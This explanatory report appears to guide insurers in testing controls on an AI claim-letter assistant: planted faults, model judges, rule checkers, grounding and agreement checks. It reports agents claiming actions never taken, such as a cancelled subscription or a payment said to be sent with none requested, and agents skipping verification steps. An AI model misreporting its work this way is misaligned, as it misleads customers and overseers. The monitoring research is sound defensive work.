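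Insurance examiners already sample claims. Under the 2014 draft, they start with a small sample. If it can't rule out an error rate above 7% for claims or 10% for other practices, they take a larger second sample to estimate the rate. The draft stresses that these thresholds don't make a lower rate of violations legal.

A recent dispute outside AI was partly about sample size. In May 2026, the California Department of Insurance reported violations in 114 of 220 sampled wildfire claims, out of about 11,300 (*California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling*, 2026). State Farm called this "a thin sample" (Carrier Management, 2026). If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of claims with violations is about 45% to 58%, and allowing for the 11,300 total narrows the interval's width by only about 1%, so the objection to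 the sample's size is weak. State Farm also objected that most of the issues were administrative, but that concerns severity, which a larger sample would not settle.

### Errors too rare for random sampling

If one letter in 10,000 wrongly refuses a large claim, a random sample would need about 30,000 letters for a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. That is more letters than the insurer sends in a year, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours.

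The insurer can instead check the claims where such errors are likely. If nearly all of them occur in the 2% of claims with a disputed exclusion, the rate among those claims is about one in 200, and checking 598 of them gives the same chance of finding an error. The insurer receives only 400 such claims a year, so handlers could check them all. Similarly, under *AS 2315*, auditors should examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling. If a new system has no past letters to check, testers can write claims with disputed exclusions themselves.

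NAIC allows examiners to target a narrow group of claims but expects them to select files at random within it, and prefers that the company under examination not choose the files. The AI team shouldn't choose its own test claims either. NAIC's *Market Regulation Handbook* also calls for larger samples in areas of special emphasis.

The error rate in a targeted sample is not the overall error rate. If testers find five errors in 500 claims with disputed exclusions and one in 500 other claims, the combined rate is 0.6%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares of all claims, 2% and 98%, gives about 0.2%. Testers also need the random part of the sample because they can only target errors they have thought of.

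## Rule-based checks and model judges measured with planted faults

To correct for an imperfect judge, an insurer has to know how often it misses faulty letters and how often it flags good ones. Collecting faulty letters from real work is slow. If 1% are faulty, handlers would have to read about 10,000 letters to find 100. Putting errors into correct letters is much quicker. The same method works for rule-based checks. These are ordinary code that tests an output, or a record of the assistant's actions, against fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same input.

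Software testers have planted faults since the 1970s, a practice called mutation testing. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and run the test suite. If every test still passes, the suite has a gap. With a claim assistant, the tester changes the letter instead of the program and runs the control on it instead of a test suite.

### Planting a fault

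Changing £2,550 to £2,950 in one correct letter was enough for a quick check of the criteria. To measure a control, the tester makes several faulty copies of each correct letter, with a different error in each, and records each error and its location. The tester then gives the control each letter separately, without indicating which ones are faulty.

Correct originals can be hard to find. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Letters that an insurer has already sent may also contain unnoticed errors, so a handler should check each one before using it as an original.

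The faulty copies also need checking. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Similarly, a tester who deletes the excess from the second paragraph of a claim letter may miss another mention of it in the fourth. It also helps to include some harmless edits, such as changing "£2,550" to "£2,550.00", because a control that flags them is reacting to the editing rather than to a fault.

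### Why the detection rate isn't enough

The detection rate is the share of faulty copies that a control flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct originals that it flags. Paired discrimination is the first rate minus the second. If $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the control flags only the faulty copy, $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the original, and $n$ the number of pairs, then

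$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

Suppose a judge examines 100 pairs of claim letters:

| | Flags the original | Accepts the original |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags the faulty copy** | 30 | 50 |
| **Accepts the faulty copy** | 2 | 18 |

The judge has a detection rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 32% and a paired discrimination of 0.48. The 30 pairs in which it flags both letters raise the detection rate, but they are not evidence that it detected the error. A judge that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% and a paired discrimination of zero. With one faulty copy per original, paired discrimination equals Youden's J, measured on matched letters.

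*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk that handles refunds, which is fairly close to claims work. The correct procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount and reply. The test set had 100 correct records and 300 with a planted fault. A small judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 297 of the faulty records, a detection rate of 99%, but it also flagged every correct one. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, was a respectable 0.85, but a judge that flagged everything would have scored about the same because three-quarters of the records were faulty.

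A larger judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way of seeing them. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking eligibility. The judge still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged their correct originals just as often. Two months later, Mohammadi ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the serving software, and the rates fell to between 20% and 26%. Someone who tracked only the detection rate would have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, when it had never detected them at all.

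### Planted errors in clinical work

The most useful study for an insurer is probably Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (November 2026). It used the paired method on AI agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs, tests and referrals in electronic health records. The tasks came from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 that physicians wrote for a simulated records system with 100 patients. Only three of those tasks required a drug order, so Ghafouri added 15 more.

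Two agents attempted every task twice, for 1,260 runs in total. A run could serve as a correct original only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader, which has reference answers, and a stricter rule-based checker that goes through the record step by step. Scripted records stood in where no run qualified. This gave 193 originals, 56 of them scripted. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of fault, and 60 copies with harmless edits.

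Six judges examined all 669 records under eight combinations of evidence and instructions, giving 32,112 verdicts. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These are the average results when the judges had to check each step:

| What the judge sees | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged by the fault | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
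| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When Ghafouri asked for an overall verdict instead, judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records. They couldn't tell faulty records from correct ones even when the fault had changed the answer. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to someone who can't see the laboratory result. Similarly, a judge that reads only the claim letter can't tell whether £2,950 is correct.

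Tool calls show which steps the agent took, so a judge that sees them can spot a missing one. The system's responses show what the agent found. Including them cut the false alarm rate from 39% to 7% and raised paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.64. Including the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning repeats the wrong value as if it were established. The claim assistant's judge should therefore see the policy text and claim data that the assistant retrieved, but the insurer can probably leave out the assistant's explanation of its own work.

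### Which control caught which fault

The fault types translate quite well into errors on a household claim. The percentages below are Ghafouri's medical results for judges with the full record, and the examples from claim 1047 are invented:

| Planted fault in medicine | Similar error on claim 1047 | Rule checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The assistant opens another customer's policy | 100% | 100% |
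| Dose ten times too high or too low | The letter offers £25,500 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | The letter allows eight days to complain instead of eight weeks | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | The letter pays for the pipe although the assistant has read the exclusion | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | The assistant proposes a payment without opening the policy | 100% | 95% |
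| Misreported value | The letter gives the excess as £200 although the policy says £250 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | The letter says that a payment is on its way, but the log contains no payment request | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | The assistant records storm damage instead of a burst pipe | 0% | 100% |

Overall, the rule checker caught 71% of the faults, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. For every type except misreported values, one of the two caught all the faults, so the faults both missed must have been misreported values, about a dozen out of 60. A second control adds less when it misses the same outputs as the first.

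The benchmark's grader caught 91%, more than either of the others alone, but it had reference answers, which an insurer doesn't have for a new claim. It also passed all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check, in which the agent placed the right order without first looking at the result that justified it. Agents sometimes skip such checks even when no fault is planted. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the result. An assistant that guesses the right payment without reading the policy would also pass a test of the amount.

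Rules suit anything that the log can settle, such as whose policy the assistant opened, whether it read the policy before drafting, and whether a payment request exists. For the claim assistant, some rules could be as short as this:

```python
def check_record(run):
    assert run.policy.customer_id == run.claim.customer_id
    assert run.step("read_policy") < run.step("draft_letter")
    assert payment_in(run.letter) == run.calculated_payment
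```

None of these lines requires the insurer to know in advance that the right answer is £2,550, so the insurer can run them on every new claim. But they would pass a letter that offers £2,950 if the calculation had wrongly included the pipe.

Judges did better on errors of meaning for which nobody had written an effective rule. The checker scored zero on wrong codes, probably because each wrong code was a valid code for something else. A rule that listed the permitted codes for each kind of loss would catch many such errors.

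The result for misreported values is the most worrying one for claim letters, because a wrong amount or excess is this kind of fault. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a record as safe. Nine of the explanations stated that the reported value contradicted the patient's record. Those judges seem to have detected the discrepancy but not treated it as a reason to fail the record. An insurer can avoid this by asking the judge only whether the two values match and having code decide pass or fail.

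### Why the clinical results may flatter the controls

Every original had to pass the rule checker before it entered the study, so the checker's false alarm rate on them is zero by construction, but the rate may be higher in real work. On the refund desk, Mohammadi added a rule that required the steps in a fixed order. It caught all 50 faults of the type it was meant to catch and flagged none of the scripted originals. When a language model ran the desk, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. A claim assistant that opens the invoice before the policy has probably done nothing wrong, but a rule about order could flag it every time.

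Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. The model that ran the refund desk went wrong in 13 of 60 runs, always by stopping too early. A judge that checked each step flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops but only six of the 13 real ones. Most of the real early stops, but none of the planted ones, ended with a reply that sounded as if the case had been resolved. An insurer should therefore add the real errors its handlers find to its set of planted faults.

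Ghafouri's records also came from short tasks in one simulated system, and 32 of the 34 originals with drug orders were scripted. Fixed rules assigned the severity of each fault, and no clinician reviewed them. Only 12 faults fell into the most severe category, so the study provides little evidence of how well judges catch the most dangerous errors. The judges tested are also well behind the best commercial models of late 2026, which may do better. MedGemma, a medically trained version of Google's Gemma 3, discriminated worse than the general model (0.73 against 0.81) and was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, missing four out of nine. A supplier that sells a judge trained for insurance should therefore have to show results from the same kind of test.

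Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of records were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be right. For an insurer that sends 20,000 letters a year, 200 of them faulty, a judge with the same rates would flag about 170 faulty letters and 510 good ones. Checking these 680 letters may be a reasonable amount of work for the handlers, but they may stop looking carefully after three false alarms in a row.

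### A checker that found every fault

In *From Prose to Properties* (October 2026), He, Liu and Chen reported a perfect detection rate for ARATest, their software for comparing the claims in research papers with the papers' own results. Someone first writes a declaration for each claim, stating which numbers to compare, in which cases, how to compare them and how much rounding to allow. Ordinary code then reports whether the claim holds, fails or remains undecided.

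To test ARATest, the researchers planted 553 faults in the results tables of two papers, for example by swapping the scores of a new method and an older one. ARATest found all 553. A model judge with the same evidence found 342 (62%), and the same model with a calculator found 319. This lower score shouldn't count as evidence against calculators, because the model called the tool in only 44 of 504 cases, and 37 of those ran into a limit on input length. None of the three controls raised a false alarm on the 19 correct cases, but 19 cases are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

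In 127 of its 211 misses, the judge correctly rejected the claim because of a different contradiction in the same evidence but didn't identify the planted one. That would be enough to stop a faulty letter, but not to tell the developer everything that needs fixing. Ignoring whether it identified the planted fault, the judge reached the right verdict in 91% of the 504 cases. But 485 of those cases were faulty, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 96%. Over five attempts at each case, the judge gave the same verdict every time in only 396 of the 504.

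ARATest's perfect score is largely due to the design of the experiment. Each planted fault reversed a comparison that the declaration covered, and the code tested exactly that comparison, so with a correct declaration, the checker could only miss a fault if it had a bug. Writing the declaration is the difficult step. Of 243 claims in 33 research projects, only 54 received a declaration that matched the claim and connected to the evidence. Most of the others needed a different kind of verification. He and colleagues point out that their result assumes faithful declarations and doesn't measure how reliably a model can write them.

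In claim letters, too, "The payment equals the covered items minus the excess" is easy to turn into code, while "The letter explains the exclusion in a way the customer will understand" is not. Where a rule is possible, it can catch errors that a careful reader would miss. ARATest found a paper whose text gave a speed-up of 8.4 times, while the training times in its table gave 8.66, and the paper's authors confirmed the mistake. 8.4 appears nowhere in the table, so a reader has to do the division to notice the error. Similarly, £2,550 appears in neither the policy nor the customer's claim, so checking it also takes a calculation.

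When He and colleagues widened the allowance for rounding, the checker began to miss small faults. An insurer whose checker accepted payment errors of up to £50 would miss a letter that deducted an excess of £200 instead of £250.

Combining code with a language model can let rules cover more of the policy. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system for reviewing non-disclosure agreements that turns a company's written guidance into formal rules and small questions. A language model answers each question from the document, and code applies the rules to the answers. For claim 1047, one question might be whether an invoice item is a repair to the pipe itself. Splitting the work this way makes each decision easier to inspect, but the rules don't catch a wrong answer from the model.

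### Telling a judge to verify

An easier improvement is to tell the judge to check for contradictions. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked two language models to review them. With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that asked for verification raised this to 22.2%. Both models are older, and current ones would probably find more.

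An error counted as found only if the review correctly identified what was wrong and where. But Alharbi gives no false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how many false alarms the extra sentence also produced. Fox and colleagues found such an increase when they compared two prompts on medical texts that physicians had labelled. The prompts were identical except that one also asked about completeness. The longer prompt raised the detection rate from 88% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 53% to 73%, so the judge flagged more texts without getting any better at telling faulty texts from correct ones.

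Instructions can make a difference, though. On the refund desk, Mohammadi showed a judge every step and asked it only whether the reply was sound. Its paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged was 0.69, and this rose to 1.00 when Mohammadi instructed it to check each step. In the clinical study, however, changing the instructions never moved discrimination by more than 0.10 when the evidence stayed the same. Adding a request for verification takes almost no effort, and an insurer should do so, but it should measure both rates before and after.

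When given only the text, one model in Alharbi's study found 36% of contradictory numbers and the other found 1%. An average over several judges can therefore hide a judge that is useless for the error that matters most. Without the extra instruction, neither model found any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. A claim letter could make a similar error by telling the customer that the policy excludes water damage when it covers it. The models found fewer errors when they were also given the papers' figures, so extra evidence doesn't always help.

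### Invented promises and missing facts

The judge that checked every step on the refund desk caught all the faults that left the reply unchanged, with no false alarms in 100 correct records. It was much worse at checking the reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented sentences to otherwise correct replies. The judge flagged an apology with a voucher all eight times, but it flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. One of those three was a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although the record contained no subscription. The judge rated the steps correct and passed the reply with a stated confidence of 0.92.

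A claim letter can state the right payment and still promise, with no basis in the claim file, that a plumber will call on Tuesday. A judge that evaluates the assistant's actions may not compare each statement in the letter with the file, so the insurer needs a separate check against the source documents.

Missing facts are even harder to detect because there is no suspicious sentence to find. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes, one correct and one with a single error, and tested eight designs of model judge. They measured how often each judge scored the faulty note below its correct version, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 0.5. (Their paper calls this measure paired discrimination, a term used here for the difference in flag rates.) Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing facts.

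Asking the judge several times, changing the wording and asking for a score instead of a verdict didn't solve this. It helped to make the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of complete notes. A longer process with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%, respectively. Both methods still missed most of the omissions.

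Claim letters should be easier, since much of the list is the same for every customer. Ordinary code can check that the letter contains the standard paragraph about complaints. It can also produce one question for each item the customer claimed, such as "Does the letter say whether the insurer will pay for the new pipe?" A judge is more likely to notice a missing answer if it is given the question.

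### Known biases of model judges

Mohammadi lists biases that earlier research found in model judges of single answers or pairs of answers. The judges may favour an answer because of its place in the comparison (position bias), because it is longer (verbosity bias) or because they generated it (self-preference). They can also be too lenient.

Position bias matters when an insurer asks a model judge which of two drafts is better. The insurer can ask again with the order reversed and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Position bias doesn't arise when the judge compares a single letter with a list of criteria. To check for verbosity bias, the tester can add a paragraph of polite filler to a faulty letter and see whether the judge now accepts it.

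The evidence on self-preference is less clear. In the clinical study, judges detected fewer faults in the records of agents from their own model family. The difference disappeared once Ghafouri controlled for the type of fault, so it may not have depended on which agent produced the record. Using a judge from a different supplier is still a sensible precaution, as long as it detects planted faults equally well.

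The models in Alharbi's study were lenient. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8, while the models, reading text only, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Subtracting a few points wouldn't fix this, because the models' scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad. The models did avoid one human failing. Their scores and detection of errors didn't change when the authors appeared to come from a prestigious university.

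A judge's stated confidence is a poor guide to its reliability, as the invented subscription suggests. Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help either. On the refund desk, a majority vote over three attempts by the same model took three times as long and brought no measurable gain. In the clinical study, all six judges combined reached a paired discrimination of about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. In both studies, the judges tended to miss the same faults.

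### Calibrating a judge

Calibrating a judge means comparing its verdicts with those of experts on the same letters, then using the comparison to set its threshold or correct its results. Handlers first label a set of letters that includes planted and real faults. The insurer uses some of these letters to write the judge's prompt and choose the score below which a letter fails. It keeps the rest to measure the detection and false alarm rates, because a judge can appear more accurate on the letters used to develop it. Fox and colleagues had a program rewrite a judge's prompt. The version they chose gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points below the original prompt on 47 new ones.

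Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of, for example, ten correct and ten faulty items. The results indicate which of the judge's error rates adds more uncertainty, and the experts can then spend most of their remaining time on that kind of item. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J with a confidence interval, separately for each model whose answers the judge marks. For the judge with a J of 0.09 on one model's biology answers, the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so it may have been no better than chance. In such a case, Fiedler advises more caution about every estimate based on the judge, and switching to a different correction formula doesn't make a weak judge reliable.

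A calibration applies only to the letters and software that the insurer used for it. Fox and colleagues found that none of the thresholds from their benchmark carried over to real notes from commercial products. Flag rates on the refund desk changed after an update to the serving software, which is another reason to repeat the calibration when anything in the system changes.

The mix of planted faults also affects the overall detection rate. In the clinical study, a majority of judges caught 87% of the faults, but only about one fault in seven was a misreported value. If half of an insurer's real errors were misreported values and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven types, the judges would catch only about 65%, assuming the same detection rate for each type. An insurer should therefore measure detection for each type of error and weight the results by how often its handlers see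 that type in real letters.

### The nearest evidence from insurance

As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable insurance study in which researchers plant errors in claim letters or decisions and test controls on matched correct and faulty copies. *InsClaimBench* measures how well models decide claims, but not how well a second control catches their mistakes.

The closest evidence is from underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, had one language model draft recommendations on 500 business insurance cases and a second copy of the same model criticise them. The critic caught 87% of genuine issues, and the accuracy of the final recommendations rose from 92% to 96%. In one case, a restaurant stated in its application that it didn't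 serve alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first model recommended standard rates, and the critic flagged the contradiction.

Roy and Singh also tested 30 applications with deliberately inconsistent information. The system flagged 27 with the critic and 13 without it. This is encouraging, but the faults were planted in the applications, not in the model's output, and there were no matched consistent applications to show how often the critic would have objected anyway. Roy and Singh also report a false positive rate of 12%, but they describe it as the share of the critic's flags that were wrong, which is different from the share of correct recommendations that it flagged.

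A household insurer could run the missing study on its own letters. The number of correct originals would probably matter most, because a judge that raises no false alarms on 100 of them could still have a true false alarm rate of about 3%. At 20,000 letters a year, handlers would have to reread almost 600 good letters.

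## Checking statements against source documents and against repeated answers

On the simulated refund desk, the judge that checked every step still passed a reply about cancelling a subscription that had never existed. Catching such an invention requires a grounding check, in which a person or program compares each statement in the reply with the records. An agreement check puts the same question to a model several times, or to several models, and treats different answers as a warning. Neither method needs a correct answer prepared in advance, so an insurer can run both on every new letter as well as in testing.

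### Checking one sentence of the letter

Suppose the draft for claim 1047 offers the correct £2,550 but contains this sentence: "We cannot pay the £400 for the new pipe because your policy excludes damage caused by burst pipes." The policy covers that damage and excludes only the repair of the pipe. A customer who believed the sentence might not bother to claim next time. A grounding check would take four steps:

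1. **Split.** A language model breaks the sentence into single statements. Statement A is that the insurer will not pay the £400 for the new pipe. Statement B is that the policy excludes damage caused by burst pipes.
2. **Retrieve.** A search finds the closest passages in the policy for each statement. Here they are the clause that covers water escaping from a burst pipe and the clause that excludes repairs to the pipe itself.
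3. **Test for support.** A model decides whether the passages support the statement, contradict it or don't settle it. They support A and contradict B.
4. **Score.** One statement out of two has support, or 50%.

Each step can fail. Without the split, a judge might match "the £400 for the new pipe" with the exclusion and pass the whole sentence. But splitting can lose the connection between statements. If the letter said "We cannot pay the £400 because you have an excess of £250", both halves would be true and only the "because" would be wrong, so the reason needs to be a separate statement. If the search misses the clause on burst pipes, the judge has no text that contradicts B.

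For the third step, some products use a small entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. These models need little computing power, but *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) warns that they can miss an error that stays on the source's topic. Statement B is an error of this kind, since nearly all its words appear in the policy. As with the acceptance criteria, a letter with one contradicted statement should fail, whatever its average score.

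### What a medical verifier let through

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (November 2026) tested these steps in detail in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They gave GPT-5.4 160 questions about four European heart guidelines, without showing it the guidelines. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared each claim with the five closest passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that the smaller model had refuted. They ran each question three times with each of four search setups, for a total of 1,920 runs.

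To find out what the verifier had missed, a practising internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts, and judged five of them wrong. The sample deliberately included too many doubtful claims. GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, had re-examined 300 accepted claims and disputed 11. The internist reviewed all 11, of which three were wrong (27.3%), and 89 of the other 289, of which two were wrong (2.2%). Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives the estimated miss rate:

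$$\frac{289}{300} \times 2.2\% + \frac{11}{300} \times 27.3\% \approx 3.2\%$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%.

All five errors misstated a limit or category, and none was a fabrication. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. One left 130 out of a blood-pressure target range that includes it, one turned a Class IIa recommendation into the stronger Class I, and one added genetic types to a rule about exercise. A claim letter could contain the same kind of error, such as giving a customer 30 days to send an invoice when the policy allows 28. Masimov and colleagues estimate that a check comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five. An insurer could use ordinary code to look up every number in the letter.

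The 3.2% miss rate is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, so it can be low even when the verifier misses most of the wrong claims. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, of which about 450 may have been wrong, and correctly refuted 284. On these figures, it caught only about 40% of the wrong claims, though the interval around the miss rate means the share could be anywhere from 23% to 75%.

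The paper also reports genuine errors in only 1.7% of final answers, but this counts only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end. The about 450 errors that the verifier accepted, roughly one for every four answers, would add to that figure unless the rewriting happened to remove them.

The verifier's objections weren't reliable either. Of its 606 refutations, 47% caught real errors and 39% were the verifier's own mistakes. In most of the rest, the claim followed another source or another edition of a guideline. Acting on false objections introduced new errors. Of the 49 genuine errors the verifier was still flagging in final answers, 17 came from the rewriting. An insurer should therefore be wary of software that rewrites a letter whenever a checker flags a claim.

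A single run of the process caught 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors the audit had confirmed, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so a run may have missed some errors because GPT-5.4 hadn't made them in that answer. Checking one finished letter three times could therefore bring a smaller gain.

The study relied on a single internist and on models from one supplier. GPT-5.4 also wrote without source documents and was instructed not to hedge, whereas the claim assistant is given the policy. The exact rates therefore won't apply to claim letters. The most useful result for an insurer is probably the difference between disputed and undisputed claims, because it suggests which letters a person should read first. The 27.3% comes from only 11 disputed claims, though, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 57%.

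### Asking the same model again

Suppose the insurer drafts the letter for claim 1047 ten times, and seven drafts offer £2,550 while three offer £2,950. Only one amount can be right, so the insurer can tell that at least three drafts are wrong without checking the policy.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, applied this reasoning to computer programs. They had each model write ten programs for the same task and ran them on about 1,000 generated inputs. Incoherence, $I$, is the probability that two randomly chosen programs give different outputs for the same input. When two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, so $I$ can't be greater than the first program's chance of being wrong plus the second's. If $E$ is the error rate, then

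$$I \le 2E$$

Two random picks from the ten drafts differ 42% of the time, so the error rate must be at least 21%. It is actually 30%, because the policy supports the £2,550 given in seven of the drafts.

Across 16 models, this method flagged 69% of the tasks with faulty programs on one set of short Python exercises and 66% on another. It can't raise a false alarm about a task on which the model is always right. But an alarm applies to the whole set of programs, and the program someone wants to use may be correct. When the programs agreed, the average error rate was 19% on the first set and 5% on the second, compared with 30% and 11% overall.

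Generating more attempts detects more errors, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks on the first set, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54% to 81%, because the programs became more varied. An insurer that runs its assistant at temperature zero would get almost identical drafts whether they were right or wrong.

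The method works only for questions with a single correct answer, such as how much the payment is or whether the policy covers the pipe, and not for the wording of the letter.

### Errors that repeat

If the application always cuts off the page of exclusions, all ten drafts will offer £2,950 and pass the agreement check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, drew 15 more answers to each, and separated the errors whose meaning stayed the same from those whose meaning varied.

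They then tested several detectors, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Larger models made fewer of the varied errors but as many or slightly more self-consistent ones. These were fairly small open models, but if the pattern holds for newer ones, agreement checks will find a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

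*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement was a weak sign of correctness, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on about three-quarters of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and these questions were near the limit of its ability. A current model should do better on routine claims, but an insurer would have to measure by how much.

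### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are less optimistic. If two judges accept false statements with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a false statement is

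$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two judge models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true-or-false claims, mainly with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across different families. With these correlations, two judges from the same family would both accept 4.2% of false statements. Choosing judges from different families would lower this to 3.3%, which is still more than three times the rate for independent errors.

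The measured benefit was even smaller. Two judges from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, while two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Each judge's accuracy mattered more than its family. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of accurate models were more strongly correlated, so these models may be harder to pair.

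The two studies' results probably differ so much because they asked different kinds of question. An open trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two models rarely give the same one, whereas a true-or-false question has only one. Claims decisions are closer to true-or-false questions, since two models that both overlook the exclusion will both offer £2,950.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest asking a judge about a statement and its opposite in separate requests. The insurer can ask whether "the policy covers the new pipe" is true and whether "the policy does not cover the new pipe" is true. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two judges both do this, they share an error, and the insurer can count it without knowing the right answer. This check can't detect a judge that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers don't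 contradict each other.

### Comparing detectors

Researchers usually call a false or unsupported statement a hallucination, and many tools exist to detect them. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compared five on six sets of questions that a model had answered from documents. Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model, which combines a model's assessment of its own answer with agreement between repeated answers, was in the top two on all six. Cleanlab also hosts the study's code, so an independent repeat would be welcome. On both financial sets, an ordinary model judge was also in the top two, ahead of models trained specifically to detect hallucinations. On a set that required counting and arithmetic, only Cleanlab's tool and the ordinary judge seemed useful, which is another reason to use code to check the payment.

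Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. None of the 16 checks single statements against the documents. They rely on repeated answers, word probabilities or the model's internal activity instead. The table gives the range of AUROC over four small open models for two tasks close to claims work:

| Detector | What it uses | Answers from documents (RAGTruth) | Summaries (XSum) |
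|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate | 0.60–0.68 | 0.51–0.56 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Contradictions between repeated answers | 0.61–0.71 | 0.59–0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings in repeated answers | 0.51–0.61 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Perplexity | Probability of each word | 0.62–0.74 | 0.54–0.64 |
| MIND | Internal activity | 0.63–0.84 | 0.59–0.67 |

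No type of detector scored best in every test, and an insurer that rents its model usually can't see the internal activity that the best detectors need. GPT-4o-mini labeled which answers were hallucinations, so its mistakes affect every score. Still, the low scores on summaries suggest that an insurer shouldn't rely on any of these detectors alone to approve a claim summary.

Detectors that do compare an answer with its source have scored higher elsewhere. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.87 for AlignScore and a balanced accuracy of 74% to 77% for Vectara's detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, so Vectara's figures correspond to a Youden's J of about 0.5.

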